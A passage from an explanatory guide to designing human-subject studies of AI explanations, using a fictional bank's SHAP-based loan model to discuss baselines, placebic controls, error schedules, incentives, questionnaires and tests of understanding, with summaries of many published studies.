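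|---|---|
| No AI against advice | Whether the advice changes decisions |
| Advice against advice with an explanation | What the explanation adds to the advice |
| Empty explanation against real explanation | Whether the content matters, or only having something to read |
| Participants' accuracy against the AI's own accuracy | Whether people do better than they would by always following the AI |

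The second meal experiment shows why it helps to have several comparisons. The 18 people without AI were right 46% of the time, slightly worse than tossing a coin. Those who saw only the AI's answers were right 68% of the time, and those who also saw explanations were right 74% of the time. The explanations seem to have helped, but a participant who simply accepted every AI answer would have been right 75% of the time.

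In *Not All Explanations are Created Equal*, Shymanski, Brue and Sen (2025) argue that almost any explanation will satisfy people more than none, so they propose comparing informative explanations with placebic ones, which look like explanations but contain no new information. The idea goes back to a 1978 experiment by the psychologist Ellen Langer and colleagues, in which people were more willing to grant a request that came with a reason, even an empty one. In Shymanski and colleagues' chess experiment, the placebic explanation was "This move is the most advantageous", which players already knew because the AI always recommended the best move. The informative explanation for the same puzzle was "This forks the king and rook with your pawn". *Quality Without Usefulness* (2026) also uses a placebic control to separate the effect of an explanation's content from that of extra text.

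The choice of baseline affected the result in the Social Security experiment by Shymanski and colleagues, which compared informative explanations with placebic (empty) ones and with none. The group without explanations missed the best age by 2.87 years on average, which placed it between the other two. The informative group did significantly better than the placebic group (p = 0.003), but not significantly better than the group without explanations (p = 0.07). With only the usual baseline of no explanations, the study would have found no clear effect on this measure, although the informative group did earn significantly larger accuracy bonuses than both other groups. Placebic explanations did not make people more satisfied with the practice section than no explanations did.

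The 2018 survey suggests that even randomly generated explanations could serve as a placebo, while Shymanski and colleagues exclude random and false ones. They are right to, because a random explanation can mislead people, and a real one might do better only because it doesn't. For the bank, a suitable placebo would be a list of the inputs the model used, without their contributions. It should take up about as much space as the SHAP chart, or the study will partly measure the effect of display size.

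### How often the AI is wrong, and where

The AI's advice has to be wrong sometimes, or the study will have the same weakness as the X-ray experiment by Gaube and colleagues. But realistic error rates produce few errors to analyse. If the bank's model were right 90% of the time, a participant who assessed 24 applications would see only two or three mistakes. Researchers therefore often make the AI less accurate than it would be in real use. The simulated AI in the meal experiments, for example, was wrong on six of 24 meals.

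Extra errors can change how people treat the AI. Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026), in *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, had 577 Americans watch an AI tool attempt ten diagrams, of which it got one, three or five wrong. Participants then bid for the chance to use the tool themselves, with a reward of 50 cents for a correct diagram. The rules made it best to bid what they thought the chance was worth. Average bids fell from 27 cents after one error to 24 after three and 21 after five. Someone who expected the tool to keep succeeding at the same rate would have bid 45, 35 and 25 cents. Participants' bids fell less steeply, perhaps partly because they doubted their ability to instruct the tool.

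Bids did not differ significantly between errors on easy diagrams and errors on hard ones. This seems to conflict with *How humans evaluate AI systems for person detection in automatic train operation* (2025), in which participants rated an AI at 56 when it missed people who were easy to see, about 70 when it missed people who were barely visible, and 95 when it was perfect. The results may be compatible, because one study measured what people would pay and the other what they thought of the AI. Anthis and colleagues also found that easy errors affected answers to their questionnaire about how useful people expect AI to be, though only by a one-sided test. Easy errors may damage people's opinion of an AI more than their willingness to use it.

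How easy an error is to spot depends on the user. A loan officer may see at once that the model has counted the same debt twice, and so have a reason to trust the model less, while a borrower shown the same output notices nothing.

Nourani, King and Ragan (2020), in *The Role of Domain Expertise in User Trust*, found something similar with insects. They showed 111 people 40 photographs of insects and other arthropods, with labels from a simulated AI that was right on only 19. Some participants saw all the correct labels first, and others saw all the wrong ones first. Among people with at least a year of university courses in entomology, those who began with the errors trusted the AI much less on average. Several never recovered, including one who noticed the improvement but had found the earlier mistakes "too scandalous". The novices' trust stayed high in both orders, probably because they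 couldn't tell which labels were wrong. (Most of the novices were studying computing subjects, so the groups may have differed in AI expertise as well.)

A study in which the AI's errors happen to come early could thus make experts look more distrustful than they would with a different schedule. Buçinca and colleagues fixed the positions of the six errors, three in each half, and randomised which meals appeared in those positions.

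Errors also differ in how visible they are. *EduPanel* (2026) describes a system of three language-model agents that rates teaching videos. Experts checked ratings in which the researchers had planted errors. They caught 29% of the errors that were two points off, 41% of those three points off and 55% of those four points off, but they also objected to 10% of the correct ratings. A study that uses only glaring errors will make people look more vigilant than they are.

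An explanation can help people catch an AI's error only if it contains evidence of that error. In one of the meal examples, the AI mistook apples and beets for avocados and bacon, and people could spot the mistake by comparing the list of ingredients with the photograph. A SHAP chart for a wrongly refused loan, however, may look as reasonable as any other. Researchers who invent both the errors and the explanations should therefore check that explanations accompanying real errors are just as revealing.

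### What participants are paid for

*Incentive-Tuning* (Kaur, Salimzadeh and Gadiraju, 2026) reviewed 97 studies in which online workers made decisions with an AI. In 52 of them, workers could earn a bonus, usually for accuracy. Only 12 studies discussed how pay might have affected the results, and eight did not mention pay at all. Most researchers gave no reason for the amounts they chose.

Pay matters because checking advice takes effort. Holstein, Hemmer and colleagues (2025), in *When Thinking Pays Off*, work this out for a person who gains $\gamma$ for a correct decision, loses $\beta$ for a wrong one and pays an effort cost of $\lambda$ for solving the problem alone. If the person would be right with probability $P_H$ and the AI is right with probability $P_{AI}$, accepting the advice is the better choice whenever

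$$P_{AI} \ge P_H - \frac{\lambda}{\gamma + \beta}$$

Suppose a loan officer would be right 80% of the time alone, and the AI is right 75% of the time. She earns 8 cents for each correct decision, loses 2 cents for each wrong one, and would pay 1 cent to avoid assessing a file herself. The right-hand side is 0.80 − 0.10 = 0.70, which is below the AI's 0.75, so she should accept the advice even though she is more accurate than the AI. Her reliance would then reflect the bank's bonus more than the explanation. With a flat fee, as in the meal experiments, people have no financial reason to check the advice.

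Holstein and colleagues then gave 180 people AI advice and five minutes to classify 30 distorted images. One group earned money only for correct answers and accepted the advice without trying the task 51% of the time. For a second group, half of the possible earnings came from a bonus for solving images without accepting the advice. This group accepted the advice 13% of the time, but many participants gamed the scheme by choosing to solve the image and then entering the AI's answer. A third group could earn the bonus only when the AI was unsure. It accepted the advice 20% of the time, and copying was less common.

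Accuracy barely changed, at 64%, 63% and 65%. Holstein and colleagues report these differences as significant, but they estimate effects of about a tenth of a standard deviation, which is normally too small to detect with 60 people per group. The drop in reliance is far too large to dismiss in this way, so two studies of the same explanation can report very different reliance because they paid people differently.

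A poorly designed bonus can also backfire. In the pilot of their chess experiment, Shymanski and colleagues paid only for puzzles solved without a mistake, and players stopped being careful once they had made one. The final version instead deducted a fifth of the puzzle's bonus for each mistake. Kaur and colleagues recommend identifying the behaviour the study needs, then choosing a payment that rewards it. For most studies of decisions, that means paying for correct final decisions, whether or not they agree with the AI, and checking that participants understand the payment rule.

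### Interviews, group discussions and thinking aloud

To find out why people liked an explanation or what they thought it meant, researchers usually hold semi-structured interviews, because ratings and error counts do not show this. Everyone gets the same main questions, and the interviewer can follow up on the answers.

Haas, Högemann and Thomas (2026), in *Prescribing a dose of transparency*, interviewed 12 cardiologists, two heart failure nurses and an internist in Germany. Each participant saw one patient's predicted risk of acute heart failure with three explanations: a SHAP chart, a table of counterfactuals and an "anchor" (a rule stating which blood values were enough for the prediction). The interviewers varied the order between participants. For each explanation, they asked open questions based on a published satisfaction scale, such as what was missing for a complete picture. At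 the end, participants ranked all three explanations.

Two researchers then sorted the statements into categories. Both independently coded the same eight interviews and mostly agreed (Krippendorff's alpha was 0.815, where 1 is perfect agreement). No substantially new categories appeared after the thirteenth interview.

Twelve of the 15 participants ranked the SHAP chart first. In the interviews, seven were at some point unsure what the SHAP values meant, so at least four of them ranked the chart first despite this. The interviewers cleared up the confusion, which a hospital's software might not do. Ten said the chart agreed with their own clinical judgement, which may be part of why they liked it but doesn't show that it was faithful to the model. Participants also asked for normal ranges and changes over time, useful suggestions that a rating scale would not have produced.

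The study cannot show whether any of the explanations improves decisions, and it covers only one patient. One of the interviewers had helped develop the prototype, which may have made participants more polite about it.

Interview answers depend heavily on the cases participants see. Rahman, Delaforce and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Explanations in AI-Generated Alerts*, showed 14 intensive-care doctors and nurses two correct alerts about deteriorating patients. For each alert, two explanation methods gave different reasons, or the same main reason with a different rank. These differences did not worry the participants much as long as the alert was accurate, and most said an alert should lead them to examine the patient anyway. They may well do so, but the researchers could not observe this with a desktop prototype, and the interviews included no false alerts with convincing explanations.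 Rahman and colleagues sent their preliminary findings to the participants for correction, and eight replied. This is a good way to catch misunderstandings, but it can't reveal whether people would act as they say.

In a focus group, several people discuss the explanations together. Participants challenge each other's readings of a chart and may raise points that nobody would have mentioned alone, but they also influence each other. A junior loan officer is unlikely to admit that she can't read a chart after her manager has called it obvious, and borrowers may defer to anyone who works at a bank. Novices and experts should therefore meet separately, and researchers should collect individual ratings before the discussion begins, because participants' opinions are no longer independent afterwards.

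Interviews and discussions usually take place after the task, when people may have forgotten what they did or may make up a tidy reason for it. In think-aloud sessions, participants say what they are thinking as they do the task, which avoids some of these problems. Haas and colleagues describe earlier think-aloud sessions on sepsis treatment, in which clinicians weighed parts of the AI's advice against their own judgement rather than simply accepting or rejecting it.

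Asking people to think aloud may change the behaviour it is meant to reveal. Buçinca and colleagues had 11 people, mostly graduate students, do the real meal task while thinking aloud. Eight preferred the examples and ten found them easier to understand. This resembles the result of the proxy task, although these participants were making their own decisions. The researchers suspect that having to talk about the explanations made people study them. They compare this to cognitive forcing, in which people are made to think before they accept advice, for instance by deciding first.

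With 11 people, this is only a suspicion. Graduate students in a laboratory may also study explanations more carefully than online workers, whether or not they think aloud. A researcher could test the idea by randomly assigning half of the participants to think aloud. Until someone does, it is safer to measure reliance in people who work silently, and to use thinking aloud to find out how people interpret an explanation.

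### The design of the invented loan study

The fictional bank now decides to run a full study with 60 loan officers and 60 borrowers. The borrowers have no training in lending, so they are domain novices. Few people in either group know much about machine learning. Within each group, the bank randomly assigns 30 people to see the model's advice alone and 30 to see the advice with a SHAP chart.

Everyone decides whether to approve or refuse the same 24 applications. The bank takes these from loans it granted before it had the model, because nobody can know whether a refused applicant would have repaid. Approving a loan that was repaid counts as right, and so does refusing one that ended in default. This standard is crude, since a risky applicant may have been lucky, but it is the same for everyone.

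The model's advice is right on 18 applications and wrong on six. It advises approving three applicants who defaulted and refusing three who repaid. Each half of the study contains three errors, in random positions. The bank chose the cases to get this ratio, so the model's 75% accuracy in the study is not an estimate of its accuracy in daily use. Participants learn that the model makes mistakes but not how many. They receive a fixed fee and a bonus for each correct decision.

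This design can show what the chart adds to the advice for each group. Without a no-AI condition, it can't show whether the advice itself helps, and without a placebic explanation, it can't separate the effect of the chart's content from the effect of having a chart at all. Adding both conditions would double the number of loan officers needed to 120, more than the bank can spare.

The study's precision is also limited. If people's scores on the six wrong recommendations have a standard deviation of 25 percentage points, the 95% confidence interval for the chart's effect on the loan officers extends about 13 points in each direction. The interval for the difference between the chart's effects on officers and borrowers extends about 18 points in each direction, so the bank will detect only a large difference between the groups.

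## Asking people whether an explanation is clear

The hypothetical bank also wants to know whether its loan officers and borrowers find the SHAP chart clear. It could use a published questionnaire, ask a single question, or show people several explanations and have them pick the best. All three methods measure people's opinions of an explanation without testing what they learned from it, and they can produce different answers about the same chart.

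### Two published questionnaires

Many researchers use or adapt the Explanation Satisfaction Scale, which Hoffman, Mueller and colleagues (2018) introduced in *Metrics for Explainable AI*. They define satisfaction as the degree to which people feel that they understand the AI system. Participants rate eight statements from 1 (disagree strongly) to 5 (agree strongly), and researchers add up or average the answers. The statements cover much more than a feeling of understanding:

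| The explanation… | Topic |
|---|---|
| helps me understand how the system works | Perceived understanding |
| is satisfying | General satisfaction |
| has enough detail | Sufficiency |
| seems complete | Sufficiency |
| tells me how to use the system | Usefulness |
| is useful to my goals | Usefulness |
| shows me how accurate the system is | The AI's accuracy |
| lets me judge when to trust the system and when not to | Trust |

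Suppose a borrower gives 5 to the first four statements and 3 to the rest, while a loan officer does the opposite. Both give the chart 32 out of 40, although the borrower finds it clear but not very useful and the officer finds it useful but not very clear. The last statement also builds in a correlation between satisfaction and trust. A researcher interested only in clarity should use only the statements about it, or at least report each statement's answers separately.

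Hoffman and colleagues concluded that the scale is valid, but their evidence is weak. They asked 35 people at a meeting of explainable AI researchers whether each of nine draft statements was essential, useful or unnecessary, and dropped one about irrelevant details that many found confusing. Eight students and junior researchers then used the scale to rate good and bad explanations of things like cruise control. The good explanations averaged 42.75 points and the bad ones 30.00, a difference that was not quite significant. Since the final scale has a maximum of 40, these ratings must come from another version, perhaps the nine-statement draft. The test was also easy, because the bad explanations contained irrelevant details and false statements. The scale's reliability is better supported, with a Cronbach's alpha of 0.86 in the original work and 0.746 in *Uncertainty Awareness and Trust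 in Explainable AI* (2025).

Researchers often change the wording of the statements or the name of the scale. *Explaining AI Without Code* (2026) uses all eight statements but rewords them to refer to "the trained model". *Preliminary Quantitative Study on Explainability and Trust in AI Systems* (2025) uses seven of them, almost word for word, as an "explainability scale" that supposedly covers perceived correctness and coherence. Readers can therefore identify the scale more reliably by its statements, which good studies print in an appendix.

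*Measuring the Quality of Explanations* introduced the System Causability Scale, which follows the format of the System Usability Scale, a short questionnaire about software. Participants rate ten statements from 1 to 5, and researchers usually divide the total by 50 for a score between 0.2 and 1. Some statements are about clarity, such as whether participants understood the explanation without support. Others are about whether the data included all known causes, whether participants could change the level of detail, and whether the explanation arrived promptly.

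Several of these statements suit experts better than novices. Borrowers cannot judge whether the data included all the relevant causes of default, and they don't work in lending, so they cannot say whether they understood the explanation in the context of their work. A printed SHAP chart would also score lower with both groups because readers cannot change its level of detail.

The original publication illustrates the scale with one doctor who applied it to a tool for predicting heart disease, but this does not validate the scale. Experts later reviewed the statements for an Italian translation, described in *Quality of explanation of xAI from the prespective of Italian end-users* (2025). In response, the researchers reworded three statements and dropped the eighth. In the original, that statement is about whether most people would quickly learn to understand the explanations, which participants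 can only guess.

### Single questions, and what adding text to a chart does

Many studies use a single statement for each outcome. This saves time when people rate many explanations, but one misread word affects the whole score, and researchers can't calculate alpha from one statement. *Can AI Help Explain AI?* (Truss, Schmitt and Feuerriegel, 2026) used single statements to test whether text from a language model makes explanatory charts easier to understand.

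They took seven charts from published research, including a SHAP chart of a patient's risk of death, a ranking of the factors in credit risk and a heatmap of a circuit board. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol wrote a text for each chart, explaining what the predictive model does, how to read the chart and what it shows in this case. In August 2026, 128 people on Prolific saw all seven charts twice, once with the text and once without. Half saw the versions with text first. After each chart, they rated from 1 to 5 how well they understood the way the predictive model works and how much they trusted its prediction.

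With the text, average perceived understanding rose by 0.35 points, from 3.61 to 3.96 (95% confidence interval 0.22 to 0.48), and perceived trust rose by 0.26 points, from 3.76 to 4.01 (0.14 to 0.37). These intervals allow the effect to vary from person to person. Perceived understanding rose for all seven charts, but the median participant gained only 0.14 points, equivalent to one point on one chart, and 26% rated their understanding lower with the text.

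Of the 128 participants, 53 failed at least one attention check. Most of them failed a question about whether 2010 came after 1990, but the answer key for that question may have been faulty. The gains were similar among those who passed every check.

The gains were largest among people who rarely used explainable AI tools. Novices may benefit most, but these people also gave lower ratings to begin with, so their ratings had more room to rise. Also, 59% of participants said they used explainable AI tools at least weekly, which is surprisingly many for an online panel, so some may have been thinking of ordinary chatbots.

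The experiment can't show that anyone understood the charts better, because nobody had to answer a question about them. Most participants also can't have read all of the text about the circuit board. It has about 200 words, which would take most adults around 50 seconds to read, but the median participant spent 14.8 seconds on that page, including the time to give ratings. The median for the version without text was 16 seconds. Half of the participants had already seen the chart, but none had seen the text. Yet this chart had the largest gain in perceived understanding, at 0.53 points.

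In an earlier study with the same charts, 63 people saw texts by the older GPT-4o and spent almost twice as long on pages with text as on pages without. Their gains were only slightly larger (0.43 for understanding and 0.30 for trust). Some of the effect may come simply from seeing an explanation there. Truss and colleagues acknowledge that a logical-sounding text could have given people an illusion of understanding.

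### Why one self-rating can't explain another

Truss and colleagues also wanted to know whether people trusted the predictions more because they understood them better. They ran a mediation analysis, which estimates how much of an effect on one outcome passes through another. For each participant, they calculated how much both ratings changed when the text was present. Perceived understanding rose by $a = 0.351$ on average, and each additional point of understanding went with $b = 0.682$ additional points of trust. The effect that appears to pass through understanding is therefore

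$$a \times b = 0.351 \times 0.682 \approx 0.239$$

This is nearly all of the total rise in trust, which was 0.255 in this analysis.

But the researchers randomised only the order in which people saw the versions with and without text, not how well people understood the charts. Suppose the text only makes people like the page more, and that liking it raises each person's understanding rating by some amount and their trust rating by 70% of that amount. If understanding ratings rise by 0.35 on average, trust ratings rise by 0.245. The analysis would attribute the whole rise in trust ratings to understanding, even though understanding had no influence on trust.

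Trust could also increase perceived understanding, since people who trust a model may feel that they understand it. Based on the published figures, the same analysis with the roles reversed would attribute about 0.22 of the 0.35-point rise in perceived understanding to trust. Truss and colleagues accept that their analysis does not establish a cause.

Shared-method bias can also make two measures correlate, simply because the same person answered both at the same moment on the same kind of scale. Someone who tends to give high ratings, or is in a good mood, will rate both understanding and trust highly. Measuring the two in different ways helps, for example by testing understanding with questions that have checkable answers. To find out whether understanding causes trust, the bank could teach a random half of its participants to read SHAP charts, check that they had learned to do so, and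 then compare the two groups' trust in the model. Even then, the lesson might affect trust in some other way, for instance by making the bank look competent.

### Comparing explanations side by side

Truss and colleagues had people rate each version on its own page. Naveed, Shajalal and colleagues (2026), in *Leveraging Mental Models for Human-Centered Explanations*, instead showed two explanations together, both about whether an online product review was fake. One highlighted words in the review. The other listed reasons written by ChatGPT, for example that the reviewer had described the same toy as a Christmas present for a daughter and a birthday present for a son.

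The 166 participants compared the two explanations for each of six reviews, spending at least two minutes on each. They answered every question on a scale from −2 (highlighting much better) to +2 (text much better). They preferred the text on every measure, with average scores of 1.33 for satisfaction, 1.31 for understandability and 1.22 for trust. They also said it took less effort, with an average of 0.83. Naveed and colleagues treated the 996 comparisons as if each came from a different person, which makes the averages look more precise than they are, but the preference is too strong for this to matter.

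It is less clear what people preferred about the text. The highlighting came from a different AI than the one that wrote the reasons, so the comparison was between two whole systems. ChatGPT was told to write a "convincing, trustworthy explanation", and high trust ratings may partly show that it complied. It was also told to give the kinds of reasons that people had mentioned in interviews, whether or not these had led it to its verdict, so the text could be very clear and still be unfaithful.

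The questionnaire also did not separate the qualities it was meant to measure. After allowing for measurement error, understandability had a correlation of 0.99 with satisfaction and 0.97 with trust, even though each scale had an acceptable alpha, between 0.71 and 0.88. Naveed and colleagues attribute this to a halo effect, in which a general impression affects every answer. Their results are good evidence of one overall preference, but not of separate advantages in clarity and trust.

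Effort correlated much more weakly with the other qualities (0.21 to 0.35). It may be a distinct quality, but the effort questions were also the only ones where choosing an explanation meant criticising it, so anyone who kept clicking the same side without reading would have weakened these correlations.

The scale in this study measures only which explanation people prefer, so an average of 1.3 does not mean a larger effect than the 0.35 points that Truss and colleagues found. Loan officers could strongly prefer a paragraph to a SHAP chart while finding both confusing.

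Rankings also don't show how clear people find each explanation. Suppose a loan officer gives clarity ratings of 6, 5 and 7 to a SHAP chart, a counterfactual and a paragraph, while a borrower gives them 3, 2 and 4. Their rankings would be identical. This helps if the officer just gives higher ratings to everything, but it loses important information if the borrower can't make sense of any of them. Unless people can report a tie, ranking can make them order explanations they find equally clear. It is best to have people rate each explanation first and then rank them.

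### Which explanations clinicians prefer

In *Which explanations do clinicians prefer?*, Bergomi, Nicora and colleagues (2025) collected both ratings and choices from experts. Ten clinicians in Pavia, Italy, half in emergency medicine and half in infectious diseases, each reviewed ten real COVID-19 patients. An AI predicted whether each patient needed a hospital bed or could go home. The clinicians saw a SHAP chart, a small decision tree and a Bayesian network (a diagram of how factors influence one another). They had watched a video on how to read all three.

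The clinicians rated each explanation from 1 to 6 on whether it was intuitively understandable and whether it helped them decide. Bergomi and colleagues adapted these two items from the Explanation Satisfaction Scale and left out the rest to avoid overloading the clinicians. At the end of each case, the clinicians picked the explanation they found most "suitable and intuitive", although suitability and intuitiveness are different qualities.

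The SHAP chart was the overall favourite. The infectious-disease specialists picked it 72% of the time and the emergency doctors 44%. The emergency doctors chose the decision tree 36% of the time. One of them, thinking aloud, said the tree resembled the flowcharts emergency doctors have in their heads, so familiarity may explain part of the difference.

The ratings depended heavily on who gave them. Two clinicians, one from each specialty, rated the explanations for each patient, and no pair reached even moderate agreement (a weighted kappa of 0.4, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance). Bergomi and colleagues report that the specialties differed significantly in how understandable they found the Bayesian network (p < 0.001). But with only five clinicians in each specialty, a test that counted each person once couldn't have produced such a small p-value. The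 test must have treated ratings by the same person as independent, so the difference is much less certain than it appears.

A clear explanation also did not seem to help the clinicians spot the AI's errors. They agreed with 86% of its predictions, although half were wrong. Even if they agreed with every correct prediction, they also agreed with 72% of the wrong ones. Some of these cases were probably borderline, and a prediction counted as wrong if it differed from what the hospital had done during the pandemic. The clinicians saw all three explanations before answering, so we cannot tell whether the SHAP chart made them more or less likely to agree.

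### Common problems and what to do about them

Fluent wording can make an unfaithful explanation seem clear, as Sun (2026) notes in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*. Novices may be especially likely to be misled this way. Shymanski and colleagues cite a review by Lopes and colleagues, who consider satisfaction ratings more useful from experts than from lay people because experts know more about the subject and the system.

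To measure how much the wording affects ratings, the bank could write two paragraphs of the same length and style. One would give the factors the model relied on, and the other would give plausible factors it ignored. If people rate both equally clear, their ratings can't be used to judge whether the explanation is faithful. The bank should tell participants about the false paragraphs afterwards.

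Agreement bias is the tendency to agree with statements whatever they claim. The Explanation Satisfaction Scale does not protect against it, because Hoffman and colleagues dropped the only statement on which agreement counted against the explanation. A common remedy is to pair positive statements with negative ones. Suppose a borrower would honestly rate the chart's clarity 4 out of 7 but adds a point to every answer. He gives both "The chart was clear" and "The chart was confusing" a 5. The researcher reverses the second score to 8 − 5 = 3, and the average of 5 and 3 is 4, his honest rating.

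*Impact of gist intervention on automated system interpretability and user decision making* describes a scale of this kind. It has three statements about being able to make sense of a system's results and three negated versions, with the negative word in capitals so that people don't overlook it. The scale's alpha was 0.91. Some participants will still misread negative statements, so it may be simpler to offer answers from "very unclear" to "very clear" instead of asking whether people agree.

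Ceiling effects occur when ratings are so high that they can hardly rise. In the study by Truss and colleagues, the chart with the highest average rating for understanding (4.26 out of 5) also had the smallest gain from the text (0.19). This can distort a comparison of novices and experts. If adding text raises the borrowers' average from 4.0 to 5.0 out of 7 and the officers' from 6.4 to 6.7, the bank can't conclude that the text helps borrowers more, because the officers could only have gained 0.6. A pilot study will usually reveal the problem. The bank can then use harder cases or set a higher standard for the top rating, such as "so clear that I could explain it to a colleague".

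Participants may also guess what the researchers hope to find and answer accordingly. People who see the same chart with and without a text can easily work out that the text is supposed to help. Truss and colleagues checked their results using only the first seven charts each person saw, before anyone could compare the two versions. Perceived understanding was still 0.35 points higher with the text, but perceived trust was only 0.10 points higher, which was not significant (p = 0.40). They point out that this analysis is much less precise, and that the 95% confidence interval for trust (−0.13 to 0.32) includes the original estimate. Still, the evidence that the text increased trust comes mainly from people who had seen both versions. Showing each version to a separate group avoids the problem, and asking participants at the end what they thought the study was about shows how many had guessed.

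Finally, people have different standards for "enough detail". A loan officer may want to know which debts the model counted, while a borrower may be satisfied with the word "debts". If both give the chart a 3 out of 5 for sufficient detail, the officer may think it has too little and the borrower too much. *Predicting Satisfaction of Counterfactual Explanations from Human Ratings of Explanatory Qualities* (2025) avoids this ambiguity with a complexity scale from −2 (too simple) through 0 (ideal) to +2 (too complex). Explanations that people found satisfying clustered near 0. Researchers should report how many people chose each answer, because an average of 0 could also mean that half found the explanation far too simple and half far too complex. Such a scale shows what each group wants, but researchers need a separate test of measurement invariance to check whether novices and experts use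 a whole questionnaire in the same way.

Suppose the fictional bank's first draft asks people to agree or disagree with this statement: "The AI's detailed explanation was clear and helped me trust its decision." It takes for granted that the explanation was detailed, combines clarity with trust, and invites agreement. Two questions would be better:

- How easy or difficult was it to tell from the chart which facts counted against the applicant? (1 = very difficult, 7 = very easy)
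- How much detail did the chart give you for deciding on this application? (−2 = far too little, 0 = the right amount, +2 = far too much)

The bank should ask about trust separately. It should also ask borrowers which facts counted against the applicant, because a borrower can find those facts very easy to pick out and still pick the wrong ones.

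## Testing whether people understand

To learn what people have understood from the SHAP chart, the hypothetical bank has to ask them questions about the model whose answers it can check. Researchers mainly use four kinds of test, and a participant can do well on one and badly on another.

| Test | Question in the loan study | What a good score can hide |
|---|---|---|
| Predicting the output | Will the model advise approval for this new applicant? | The participant predicted what a sensible lender would do |
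| Predicting the effect of a change | What would the model advise if this applicant's debts were 3,000 euros lower? | The explanation already gave the answer |
| Finding errors | Is this recommendation wrong, and if so, what led the model to it? | The participant knows lending, not the model |
| Explaining the model | How does the model estimate risk? Write 50 to 100 words. | The participant writes well or repeats the chart's labels |

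Predictions are the easiest to score, but people must not see the explanation for the test case if it gives away the output. Anyone who sees the bank's SHAP chart can add up its numbers and get the model's estimate without understanding the model. Scores also depend on how often the model gives each answer. If it advises approval for 70% of the test cases, a participant who always predicts approval will score 70%. The bank should use equal numbers of approvals and refusals, and include cases where the model's advice would surprise a lender.

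Questions about how changing an input would affect the model's output are closer to what a refused applicant wants to know. They show whether people know the direction of an effect and roughly how large it is. But one or two questions cover very little of a model's behavior, because an extra 3,000 euros of debt may matter a lot for one applicant and not at all for another.

Results from error-finding tests are the hardest to interpret. A loan officer may recognise a bad refusal from experience without knowing what the model did, so the bank should also ask what caused the error. The test also needs correct recommendations, because someone who objects to everything will find every error. If an officer flags five of six wrong recommendations (83%) and nine of 18 correct ones (50%), the difference is only 33 percentage points, compared with an average of zero for someone who flags cases at random.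 *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (2026) has people decide when to trust an unreliable language model, and warns that people who lack knowledge of physics or chemistry may be unable to interpret explanations in those subjects.

When people explain the model in their own words, they can reveal misconceptions that the multiple-choice questions didn't cover. These answers take more work to score than multiple-choice ones. The bank could list the claims that a correct answer should contain, have two people score each answer without knowing who wrote it, and count false claims as well as true ones. The list should include something specific to this model, or a loan officer could score well by describing lending in general. Participants at home may also have a chatbot write their answers.

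### One refused loan, three explanations

The choice of questions can decide which explanation wins. John-Mathews (2021), in *Critical Empirical Study on Black-box Explanations in AI*, asked 400 French adults to imagine that a bank's algorithm had refused them a loan of 1,500 euros over 26 months. A quarter received no explanation. The others received a points system that disclosed the whole decision rule, a SHAP explanation, or two counterfactuals about the size and length of the loan. Participants first rated their own understanding and then answered two questions on each of three topics. These are the average scores out of 2:

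| Topic | No explanation | Points system | SHAP | Counterfactuals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Which facts counted for or against the application | 1.06 | 1.36 | 1.52 | 1.16 |
| How to change the loan request to improve its chances | 0.49 | 1.36 | 0.55 | 1.05 |
| What would happen if other facts were different | 0.78 | 1.22 | 0.80 | 0.56 |

People who saw SHAP values were best at identifying which facts had counted against them. They were no better than people without an explanation at saying how to change their request, yet they felt more able to do so (4.46 against 3.97 on a seven-point scale). Counterfactuals helped people change their request but made them worse at predicting the effect of other facts. John-Mathews suspects that counterfactuals drew attention away from the facts they left out.

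Much of this pattern comes from what each explanation contains. A SHAP value shows that the size of the loan counted against the applicant, but not whether a larger or smaller loan would have been better. This is a good test question because people can't use common sense to work out that asking for 3,500 euros would have improved the applicant's chances. The points system did well on all three topics, but it described a simpler model than the other explanations did, so its advantage may come partly from the model.

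### The illusion of explanatory depth

People often believe they can explain how something works until they try. The psychologists Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil named this the illusion of explanatory depth in 2002. *Understanding, fast and shallow* (Gaviria and Corredor, 2024) describes Rozenblit and Keil's procedure. Participants learned to use a seven-point scale with examples of shallow, partial and deep understanding, and then rated how well they understood 48 things, such as zippers and can openers. They wrote step-by-step explanations of how four of these work, answered a question that required knowing the mechanism, and read an expert's explanation. Then they rated their understanding again.

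Across several versions of this procedure, people's ratings of their own understanding fell by about half a standard deviation after they tried to explain. The drop was larger for mechanisms than for facts, film plots or procedures such as cooking pasta, so general overconfidence alone does not explain it.

Experts also overestimate how well they can explain things. Gaviria and Corredor cite a study by Fisher and Keil in which graduates overestimated how well they could explain topics from their own field, but not everyday topics such as WiFi. A loan officer might therefore overestimate how well she can explain a lending decision. The study doesn't show whether she would also overestimate her understanding of a model that makes lending decisions.

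*Broad effects of shallow understanding* reports three preregistered studies in which people said they knew less about one thing after explaining something unrelated. For example, they lowered their rating of how well they understood snow formation after trying to explain a zipper. This casts doubt on the usual interpretation that explaining something makes people notice the gaps in their knowledge of it. If borrowers lower their ratings after explaining the loan model, they may just have become more modest about their knowledge in general. The bank could check this by having a random half of them explain a zipper instead.

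The wording of the rating also matters. *Subjective Understanding is Reduced by Mechanistic Framing* points out that people can confuse knowing how to use a device with knowing how its parts produce its behaviour. A loan officer who agrees that she understands "how the system works" may mean that she knows what to do with the percentage on her screen. It would be clearer to ask how well she could explain how the model turns an applicant's details into that percentage.

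### Chromik's loan experiment

Chromik, Eiband and colleagues (2021), in *I Think I Get Your Point, AI!*, adapted the procedure to explainable AI. Their participants played private lenders on a fictional website, where a model estimated each borrower's risk of missing a payment. The model combined 100 decision trees and used seven facts about the borrower. Participants saw 16 loan requests in a spreadsheet-like table. A cell was red if its fact raised the estimated risk and blue if it lowered it, with stronger colours for larger SHAP values. They could also load more requests, or invent a borrower and see the model's estimate.

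Chromik and colleagues ran the study with 40 people from a university mailing list, whom a moderator supervised by video, and with 107 crowd workers who took part alone. Most people in both groups said they had no practical knowledge of AI. After exploring the explanations, they wrote 50 to 100 words about how the model worked, took a test and saw their results. The crowd workers also began with a stage in which they saw the estimates without explanations. Participants rated their understanding from 1 to 7 after every stage:

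| Stage | Moderated participants | Crowd workers |
|---|---|---|
| Estimates without explanations | – | 4.33 |
| Estimates with SHAP values | 4.60 | 4.75 |
| Writing their own explanation | 3.95 | 4.61 |
| Taking the test | 4.10 | 4.63 |
| Seeing their results | 3.73 | 3.64 |

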